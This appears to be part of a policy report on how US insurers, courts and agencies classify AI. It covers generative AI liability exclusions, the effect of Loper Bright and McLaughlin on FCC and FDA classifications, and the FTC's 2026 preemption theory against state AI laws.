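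States regulate insurance, and an insurer licensed in a state usually has to file its forms there. Some states must approve a form before an insurer uses it. Others have "file-and-use" laws, which let an insurer use a form if the state does not reject it within a set time, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents.

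Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that licensed insurers decline, generally don't have to file their policy forms with state regulators. Many states also exempt policies for large companies, on the theory that these buyers can protect themselves. Some surplus lines insurers were using AI exclusions before ISO's took effect, so regulators had no chance to review the first ones.

### One defamatory chatbot, three endorsements

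In July 2025, ISO published three generative AI exclusions, CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, for use from January 2026. All three define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. PropertyCasualty360 reproduces the full wording.

Suppose a kitchen-fitting company uses a language model to answer questions on its website. A customer asks about a rival company, and the chatbot falsely tells her that the rival once paid a large fine for dangerous gas work. The rival sues the kitchen fitter for defamation. The two main parts of a standard policy are Coverage A, for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Without an AI exclusion, Coverage B would normally pay for the fitter's lawyers and any damages.

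Now suppose the chatbot also gives another customer bad advice about reconnecting her cooker, and her kitchen burns down.

| Endorsement | What it changes | Defamation claim | Fire claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Covered | Covered |
| CG 40 47 | Coverage A and Coverage B | Not covered | Not covered |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only | Not covered | Covered |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Outside this cover anyway | Not covered |

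A liability insurer normally pays for the defence even against a weak claim, but not when an exclusion clearly applies. In that case the fitter would have to pay its own lawyers as well as any damages, and it would owe the legal fees even if the rival eventually lost.

The exclusions apply to injury "arising out of" generative AI but do not specify how much the AI must have contributed. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes an insurance researcher's example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply. Courts in many states read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection. But they interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, so a builder who checked and corrected the estimate would have an argument for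 coverage.

The definition also leaves some cases unclear. A chatbot that gives only answers a person wrote in advance has not learned from data, so the exclusions do not apply to it. But the word "responses" might extend them to programs that few people would call generative. A trained model that labels a machine part "defective" creates a response of a sort, and an insurer facing a large claim would have a reason to argue that the exclusions apply.

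### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, introduced a much broader exclusion for three more specialised kinds of insurance, which cover company directors, professional mistakes, and people who manage pension and benefit plans. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a law firm's article in the National Law Review, reproduces the text. The exclusion applies to claims connected with any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", even if the customer did not use AI. An accountant who failed to notice that a client's bank statement was an AI forgery could lose cover for the resulting claim.

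One clause excludes claims over promises that a chatbot makes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. If Berkley had insured the airline's professional liability with this exclusion, it could have refused to pay. Another clause excludes claims over a company's statements about its own AI, such as a lawsuit by shareholders who say that the company exaggerated what its products could do.

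If the kitchen fitter had a Berkley policy for professional mistakes, the exclusion would apply to the chatbot's false statement too. It would also apply if an older, non-generative program had miscalculated the strength of a shelf, because Berkley excludes AI in general. The National Law Review article expresses doubt that the brokers, claims staff and judges who have to apply Berkley's definition will understand it.

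### Where the definitions came from

Berkley's definition of AI follows the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word. It then adds a description of systems that imitate their input data to produce "derived synthetic content", a phrase from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, some months before Berkley's exclusion became public. The revocation withdrew the definition from the government's instructions to its agencies, but private insurers could still use it in their contracts.

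Verisk's sources are harder to trace. It told Big "I" that it had drawn on "government sources and NAIC definitions" (Big "I", *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members head the state insurance departments, adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, that defines generative AI.

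The bulletin covers insurers' own AI, such as models that set prices, detect fraud or decide claims, and does not discuss whether liability policies should cover AI. It states that the laws against unfair discrimination and unfair treatment of claims still apply when a model makes the decision. Each insurer should have a written programme for managing its AI, for which it can use NIST's framework. The bulletin also describes the records that an inspector may ask to see. It is guidance that takes effect in a state only when that state's insurance department issues it, and about half the states had done so by 2025.

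The commissioners' bulletin described generative AI as producing content that resembles existing material without directly copying it, whereas ISO's forms do not require any resemblance and add "responses" and computer code. Still, if Verisk's account is right, a definition meant to protect customers from insurers' AI helped shape one that lets insurers refuse customers' claims. This change of purpose alters the effect of a broad definition, which puts more of an insurer's models under supervision in the bulletin but takes away more of the customer's cover in an exclusion.

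### Filings are not policies

Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. It had found none in mid-2025. The records came from 49 states and the District of Columbia, an average of about 82 each. One insurer that files three forms in every state can create 150 records, so the total is a poor measure of how many insurers are involved.

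The filing count is even weaker evidence of how many customers have an exclusion. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, uses the same count, but the title treats filings as policies. A single filed form could be on 100,000 policies or on none. Insurers often file a form to keep the option open, then attach it only to the policies of customers they consider risky. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

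The filings do show that large insurers are interested in AI exclusions. Rosanes reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own versions by April 2026. Insuraviews, which analyses filings, found that seven insurers accounted for over 60 percent of the AI exclusions filed between January and late April. About 40 percent were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's main policy reaches its limit.

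Insuraviews reported that state regulators had approved over 41 percent of the filings and disapproved less than 1 percent. The rest were probably still pending, or in states that do not formally approve forms. When regulators refused an exclusion, their reasons included overly broad language, a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI, and conflicts with new state AI laws. A presenter from Insuraviews said that new kinds of exclusion usually meet much more resistance. The low disapproval rate might reflect regulators' familiarity with ISO's wording, but it also suggests that state review does little to block these exclusions.

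These exclusions are an example of a classification that the people it affects may not notice. Anyone can look up a filed form, and the trade press has covered ISO's closely. But the kitchen fitter is unlikely to search a state database, and may first learn about CG 40 47 when the insurer rejects the claim. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers can also narrow cover less visibly, by changing a definition in the main policy instead of adding an exclusion.

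### The argument over excluding AI

Insurers' main defence is that they never priced this risk. Older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lam argues that exclusions let an insurer keep selling the rest of a policy, and that without them some would "just walk away from the risk". Insurers also worry about many similar claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The concern is reasonable, but ISO's forms match it poorly. An inspection system is not generative AI in the usual sense, so CG 40 47 might leave that loss covered while excluding a loss caused by a single bad sentence from a chatbot.

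John Doyle, chief executive of the large insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI only changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance for businesses, so it has a reason to want broad cover. Studer's point is still strong, because an exclusion that depends on what caused a loss is hard to apply when AI had a small part in nearly everything the customer did.

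Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was still no leading court case on how to interpret the exclusions. She expected the first disputes to involve insurance for directors and professionals, where lawsuits over AI are already common. In December, Lyons still described the disputes as yet to come.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that insurers offer full cover only to customers who manage AI risks properly, as they already do for cybersecurity. An insurer might, for example, cover the kitchen fitter's chatbot if somebody tested it and reviewed a sample of its answers every week. This would make insurers something like private regulators. It would also cost them more than attaching a standard exclusion, at least until they had enough claims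 data to know which precautions work.

Munich Re and Armilla, which works through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, have introduced insurance specifically for AI. Testudo, another company linked to Lloyd's, designed a policy that covers defamation, copyright claims, injury and property damage caused by generative AI. This policy would probably suit the kitchen fitter, but Testudo does not yet insure companies that develop AI models. Its co-founder predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately, though Testudo would benefit if they did because it sells replacement cover.

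According to Rosanes, no "admitted" policy, meaning one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state, filled the gap as of August 2026. A small business could therefore lose AI cover through a state-reviewed form and have to replace it with a policy the state had not reviewed.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers went through a similar change with hacking and data breaches. About twenty years ago they realised that ordinary policies might cover such losses because nothing in the wording excluded them. They added exclusions and began selling separate cyber insurance. In 2014 ISO introduced a widely used data breach exclusion for general liability policies.

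Insurers have kept those exclusions, and in 2026 they were still adding cyber exclusions to more kinds of policy, according to Big "I", though some let customers buy the cover back for an extra premium. Some policies for small businesses also include a little cyber cover, but exclusion has become the default. This is partly due to lock-in, because a separate cyber industry now has its own policies, pricing data and claims staff, and removing the exclusions would leave many customers with two policies for the same loss. A simpler reason is that a single attack can produce enormous claims from thousands of customers at once.

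The exclusions have lasted longer than their wording. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that an exclusion for acts of war did not apply to the drug company Merck's losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that the US government blamed on Russia. Insurers have since rewritten their war exclusions to mention cyberattacks and were filing new versions in 2026. If a court reads CG 40 47 narrowly, ISO could publish a new edition.

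AI exclusions may follow the same path, and Insuraviews expects insurers to start making exceptions for AI that customers disclose and can audit. But cyber insurance was already on sale when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, whereas AI cover is still new and scarce. Generative AI is also a tool people use for ordinary work, unlike a data breach, which is a recognisable event. If most of a company's letters, estimates and advertisements involve AI, its general liability policy would cover much less under a literal reading of CG 40 47. McMullin thinks some insurers will therefore hesitate to use such broad exclusions, because customers can switch to a competitor that covers AI for an additional premium.

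## 2024 to 2026: courts review agency classifications

Courts have become stricter with agencies that apply old statutes to new products. Since June 2024, American judges have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous federal statute means. This puts some AI categories at risk but hardly affects others, depending on how Congress worded the agency's powers.

### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, courts used a two-step test from *Chevron*, a 1984 case about the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If it hadn't, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) points out that this deference mattered only in a fairly narrow group of cases, where a court disagreed with an agency's reading but found it reasonable.

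In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a fisheries rule, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", and the majority found no exception for such statutes.

Judges can still consider an agency's view, and they give it more weight if the agency reasoned carefully and has been consistent. A reading is especially useful to them if it dates from about the time of the statute and has never changed, which gives early classifications an advantage. The FDA has treated some software as a medical device since the 1980s, so that view should carry weight. Its narrow reading of "medical information" in the decision-support criteria should carry less, because the agency adopted it in 2022, six years after Congress wrote the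 criteria.

The Supreme Court also told judges to respect any discretion that Congress actually gave an agency. Some statutes let an agency define a term or fill in the details, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its powers and explained its decision properly.

If an American statute covered every "weighing instrument", a court would now decide for itself whether that included the camera that estimates the weight of a bag of apples. The inspectorate would have much more freedom to decide if the statute covered "weighing instruments, as the inspectorate defines them".

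The same distinction applies to the FDA's work on AI. Judges make the final decision on whether a program is a "device", because that depends on the meaning of the statute. A device's class depends mainly on its risks, which Congress told the agency to assess. A competitor would therefore find it hard to persuade a court that stroke alerts belong in class III, while a company arguing that its decision-support software is not a device would have a better chance.

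*Loper Bright* can also make a category harder to change. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did this with broadband, moving it between the lightly regulated category of "information service" and the stricter one of "telecommunications service" in 2015, 2017 and 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and decided for itself that broadband is an information service, so a later FCC can't simply switch back. Older court decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* also remain in force. Courts can therefore lock in a category, as can the agency that first adopted it.

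In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, the Congressional Research Service expected the ruling to have its greatest effect in the lower courts. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016.

### The FCC classifies AI voices

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. On 8 February, the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act forbids most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed beforehand (Orrick, *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations*, 2024).

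The FCC reasoned that voice cloning falls under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) because it artificially simulates a human voice, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024). Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) reports that the ruling also covers calls where a live agent operates the voice so that he seems to be speaking himself.

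The FCC (2024) exaggerated its ruling when it announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls "illegal" with immediate effect. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's alert, notes that such calls are legal if they meet the restrictions on other artificial voices. For example, a roofing company may use a cloned voice to offer quotes if each customer has first agreed in writing to receive such calls. The FCC also announced that state attorneys general would have new tools against voice-cloning scams.

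If the roofer skips that step, the people it calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. Ten thousand calls would expose the company to claims of $5 million to $15 million. Congress set those amounts long before voice cloning existed, and the FCC applied them to AI without writing a new rule.

This classification drew attention. The FCC had asked for comments on AI and robocalls in November 2023, and the fake Biden call was national news.

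### McLaughlin lets district courts disagree

Companies had 60 days to directly challenge the FCC's ruling on AI voices, a period that ended in April 2024. The Hobbs Act sets that deadline for most FCC orders and allows only a federal court of appeals to hear a direct challenge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025). Many trial courts then treated an unchallenged FCC order as binding, even on a company that had not existed when the FCC issued it.

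In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that trial courts are not bound by the FCC's reading of the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued the drug distributor McKesson for faxing it advertisements without the opt-out notice the act requires. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025) explains that the act covers faxes sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". During the case, the FCC ruled that this term excludes online fax services, and the trial court considered itself bound by that ruling.

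The justices held, by six votes to three, that the trial court had to interpret the statute itself. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, district courts in civil enforcement cases must now reach their own view of the law while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's. The roofer can now argue in any district court that the FCC misread the word "artificial", even though the 60-day period ended long ago.

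The argument would probably fail. A computer-generated imitation of a voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, so a judge can reach the FCC's conclusion without deferring to the agency. The act's restriction on calls to home lines covers an artificial voice used "to deliver a message", and the roofer might do better arguing that a language model holding a conversation isn't delivering one. That reading is strained, though, since a sales pitch is still a message even if the customer can interrupt it.

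The written-consent requirement is more open to legal challenge than the classification of AI voices as artificial. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) requires "prior express consent", and the FCC added the word "written" for telemarketing. Kelley Drye's *FCC Declares TCPA Restrictions Apply to AI-Generated Calls* covers the 2024 ruling. The law firm's 2026 round-up of cases describes district courts that have since departed from the FCC's positions on written consent and text messages. A company could therefore accept that its AI voice is artificial and still dispute what kind of consent it needed.

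No court seems to have rejected the FCC's view of AI voices, but the cases on text messages show how courts exercise independent judgement. The FCC treats texts as calls. Federal courts in Florida and Georgia disagreed in 2026 and dismissed claims from people who had received marketing texts despite being on the national do-not-call list. A Pennsylvania court read the same law the other way and gave the FCC's view "considerable weight", according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Message Received* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims* describes a growing split. A company's duties can now depend on where somebody sues it, at least until the appeals courts settle the question.

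In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a Republican National Committee text message containing a video with a recorded voice. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026) reports that the judges agreed with the FCC that a text is a call, but based this on the statute's plain language rather than deferring to the agency. They also held that the sender had not made a call "using" a recorded voice, because the recipient had to press play. On that reasoning, a campaign could text a voter an AI-generated voice clip that the voter must press play to hear, without the consent it would need to play the same clip in a phone call.

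The FCC may also loosen the consent requirement without changing how it classifies AI voices. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices on cellphones without consent. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that callers would have to offer an opt-out and could call a person no more than three times in 30 days. The group argues that federal rules already allow such calls to landlines. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

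If the FCC granted the waiver, AI voices would remain "artificial" and roofers would still need consent. Opponents would find it harder to overturn than a new definition of "artificial", because the act expressly lets the FCC exempt cellphone calls that cost the recipient nothing.

### Laboratory tests and medical software

The FDA has already lost authority over one category of products because of *Loper Bright*. Many hospitals and laboratories design and run their own medical tests, such as genetic tests for rare diseases. For decades the FDA maintained that these tests were medical devices but mostly chose not to enforce the device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in enforcement.

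Laboratories sued, arguing that compliance would cost more than $1 billion a year. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal district court in Texas struck down the whole rule. Congress had set up a separate system for supervising laboratories, run by the agency that administers Medicare, and Jordan wrote that the FDA seemed to be trying to "circumvent that legislative decision" (quoted in Axios, *Court tosses lab developed test rule*, 2025). He also distinguished a device, which he understood as a physical product, from the professional service of designing and running a test. The FDA did not appeal and removed the rule from its regulations that September.

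Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) reports that Judge Jordan relied on *Loper Bright*. The FDA might have lost under *Chevron* too, because he thought the statutes clearly denied it the power to regulate these tests.

The FDA has treated software similarly, claiming authority over a broad group of products and leaving most of them alone. The Texas decision shows that decades of enforcement discretion do not prove an agency has the power it chose not to use. If the FDA began enforcing the device rules against a large group of health apps that it had always ignored, their makers would cite that decision.

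A general challenge to the FDA's authority over software is unlikely to succeed, although Jordan's emphasis on physical products could support one, because a program is not a physical object. In 2016 Congress excluded five kinds of software from the device definition, which would have been pointless if no software was ever a device. In 2022 it also authorised change control plans, which the FDA uses mainly for AI. Medical software also has no separate regulatory system like the one for laboratories.

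Software that a hospital makes for itself is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records to warn nurses when someone is likely to develop sepsis, and never sells it. The hospital resembles a laboratory that designs its own test, and could argue that the model is part of its professional care. Viz.ai, which sells its stroke alert to hospitals, is more like a company that sells test kits to laboratories, and the Texas decision left those kits under FDA control. The FDA could answer that software is an article no matter who writes it. But the agency's draft policy of the 1980s exempted programs that practitioners made for their own use, which would give the hospital's argument some support.

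Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's decision, but his order removed the rule nationwide. Faegre Drinker's *Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs) Do Not Qualify as ‘Devices’* (2025) traces that remedy to recent decisions of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A company that wants an AI rule removed nationwide therefore has a good reason to sue in Texas.

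### Categories that courts can barely reach

A judge needs a case before reviewing anything, and many AI classifications rarely produce one.

| Classification | What a court can usually decide |
|---|---|
| The FCC treats AI voices as "artificial" | Whether that is the best reading of the statute |
| The FDA puts stroke alerts in class II | Whether the FDA stayed within its powers and gave good reasons |
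| The FDA declines to enforce device rules for some decision support | Usually nothing |
| BIS puts a chip in 3A090 | Mainly whether BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers |
| SAE defines level 3 | Nothing, until a regulator or contract adopts the definition |

Export controls are the best protected from legal challenge, because the 2018 export-control act exempts them from the section of the Administrative Procedure Act on which *Loper Bright* rests. Nvidia could not bring an ordinary lawsuit claiming that BIS chose a TPP limit of 4,800 arbitrarily. It could bring a constitutional claim or argue that BIS had acted entirely outside the 2018 act, but the second argument would be difficult because Congress gave BIS such wide powers. Judges are also reluctant to overrule officials on national security, and a chipmaker that needs licences every year has little wish to sue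 the agency that grants them.

Guidance is hard to challenge because courts normally review only final agency action, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. An agency can argue that guidance has no legal consequences because nobody has to obey it. Warning letters are similarly hard to challenge. An appeals court held in 2012 that two FDA warning letters were not final action, so WHOOP could not easily have asked a judge whether its wristband was a device. It would normally have had to wait for the FDA to take it to court, a risk few companies want to take.

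Challenging an agency for doing too little is even harder. The Supreme Court held in a 1985 case about lethal injection drugs that courts generally can't review the FDA's decision not to enforce the law. A patient who thinks the January 2026 guidance exempts dangerous risk scores would probably lose a challenge to it for that reason. *Loper Bright* is therefore more useful to companies that want less regulation than to people who want more.

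Because private standards bodies are not agencies, a carmaker could ask a court whether California was entitled to adopt SAE's levels, but not whether SAE defined them well. Courts have more influence over insurance forms, since they interpret the wording in disputes over claims.

### The executive order on state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump tried to use agencies' existing powers against state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objected to "50 different regulatory regimes". He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

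The order gave two regulators a role in preempting, or overriding, state laws. It told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs". Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress, which suggests that the White House did not expect the agencies to override state laws on their own.

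The FCC's 90-day deadline started only when the Commerce Department published its list of state laws. No FCC standard had displaced a state AI law by early December 2026.

Such a standard would face two serious objections. First, Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, and a language model may not be either. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question without deferring to the FCC. The FCC could reply that people reach chatbots over networks it regulates, but the same argument would apply to online banking. Second, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net-neutrality laws after giving up its own authority to impose such rules on broadband.

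### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the commission approved the nine-page text by two votes to none and took comments until 31 July.

The FTC assumes that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to pursue the goals their users ask for or expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could therefore deceive customers by secretly steering its model towards another goal. Ordinary mistakes aren't deceptive, but a company may not mislead people about how often they happen. A company can avoid deceiving users by telling them what its model is designed to do, though a sentence "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

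Suppose a company sells employers a program that ranks job applicants. The company finds that the program ranks older applicants lower, and adjusts the scores to reduce the gap because it fears liability under Colorado's AI law. If it does not tell employers, the FTC could argue that it deceived them, because they expected a ranking by predicted performance and received something else. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), secret adjustments can deceive customers even when a company makes them to comply with state law. If Colorado required the deception, the FTC argues, federal law would override Colorado's.

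The order's main example was Colorado's 2024 law, which it criticised, but the state had repealed that law by the time the FTC acted (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC instead targeted the replacement, arguing that the new law could still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

The theory's weakest claim is that state and federal law conflict. The company in the example could satisfy both Colorado and the FTC by adjusting its scores and prominently disclosing the adjustment to employers. Arnold & Porter suggests a possible reply, that a state law can be an "obstacle" to federal law even if a company could obey both. The FTC might argue that Colorado pushes companies into adjustments too complicated to disclose properly. That argument would be more convincing if the FTC could point to a company that had tried and failed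 to disclose its adjustments.

Civil liberties groups rejected the proposal almost entirely. The ACLU (2026) called it "a thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law". EPIC (2026) objected that obeying a consumer-protection law isn't deceptive. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in a joint comment that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. The FTC would probably reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. This reply works for an advertisement with a false accuracy figure, but less well for a dispute over whether a chatbot's account of history is biased.

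The FTC's July proposal also makes the uncontroversial point that AI products have no exemption from the ban on deception. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees and cites recent cases over companies' claims about what their AI could do. The proposal extends the same law beyond such claims to how a company designs its model, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* observes.

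Steptoe also notes that the FTC framed its policy statement as guidance, which protects it from an early lawsuit but leaves it without the force of law. The statement therefore cannot override a state statute by itself. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's published view that its drug-labelling rules overrode state lawsuits, partly because the FDA had not asked for comments on it. The FTC did ask for comments, but it would still have to persuade a judge that Congress's ban on deception overrides the state law.

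*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the argument continuing outside the courts at the start of December, with a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreeing. Colorado may provide the first real test, since its new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If the state accuses a company of discrimination, the company could raise the FTC's theory as a defence, but the judge would not have to accept it.
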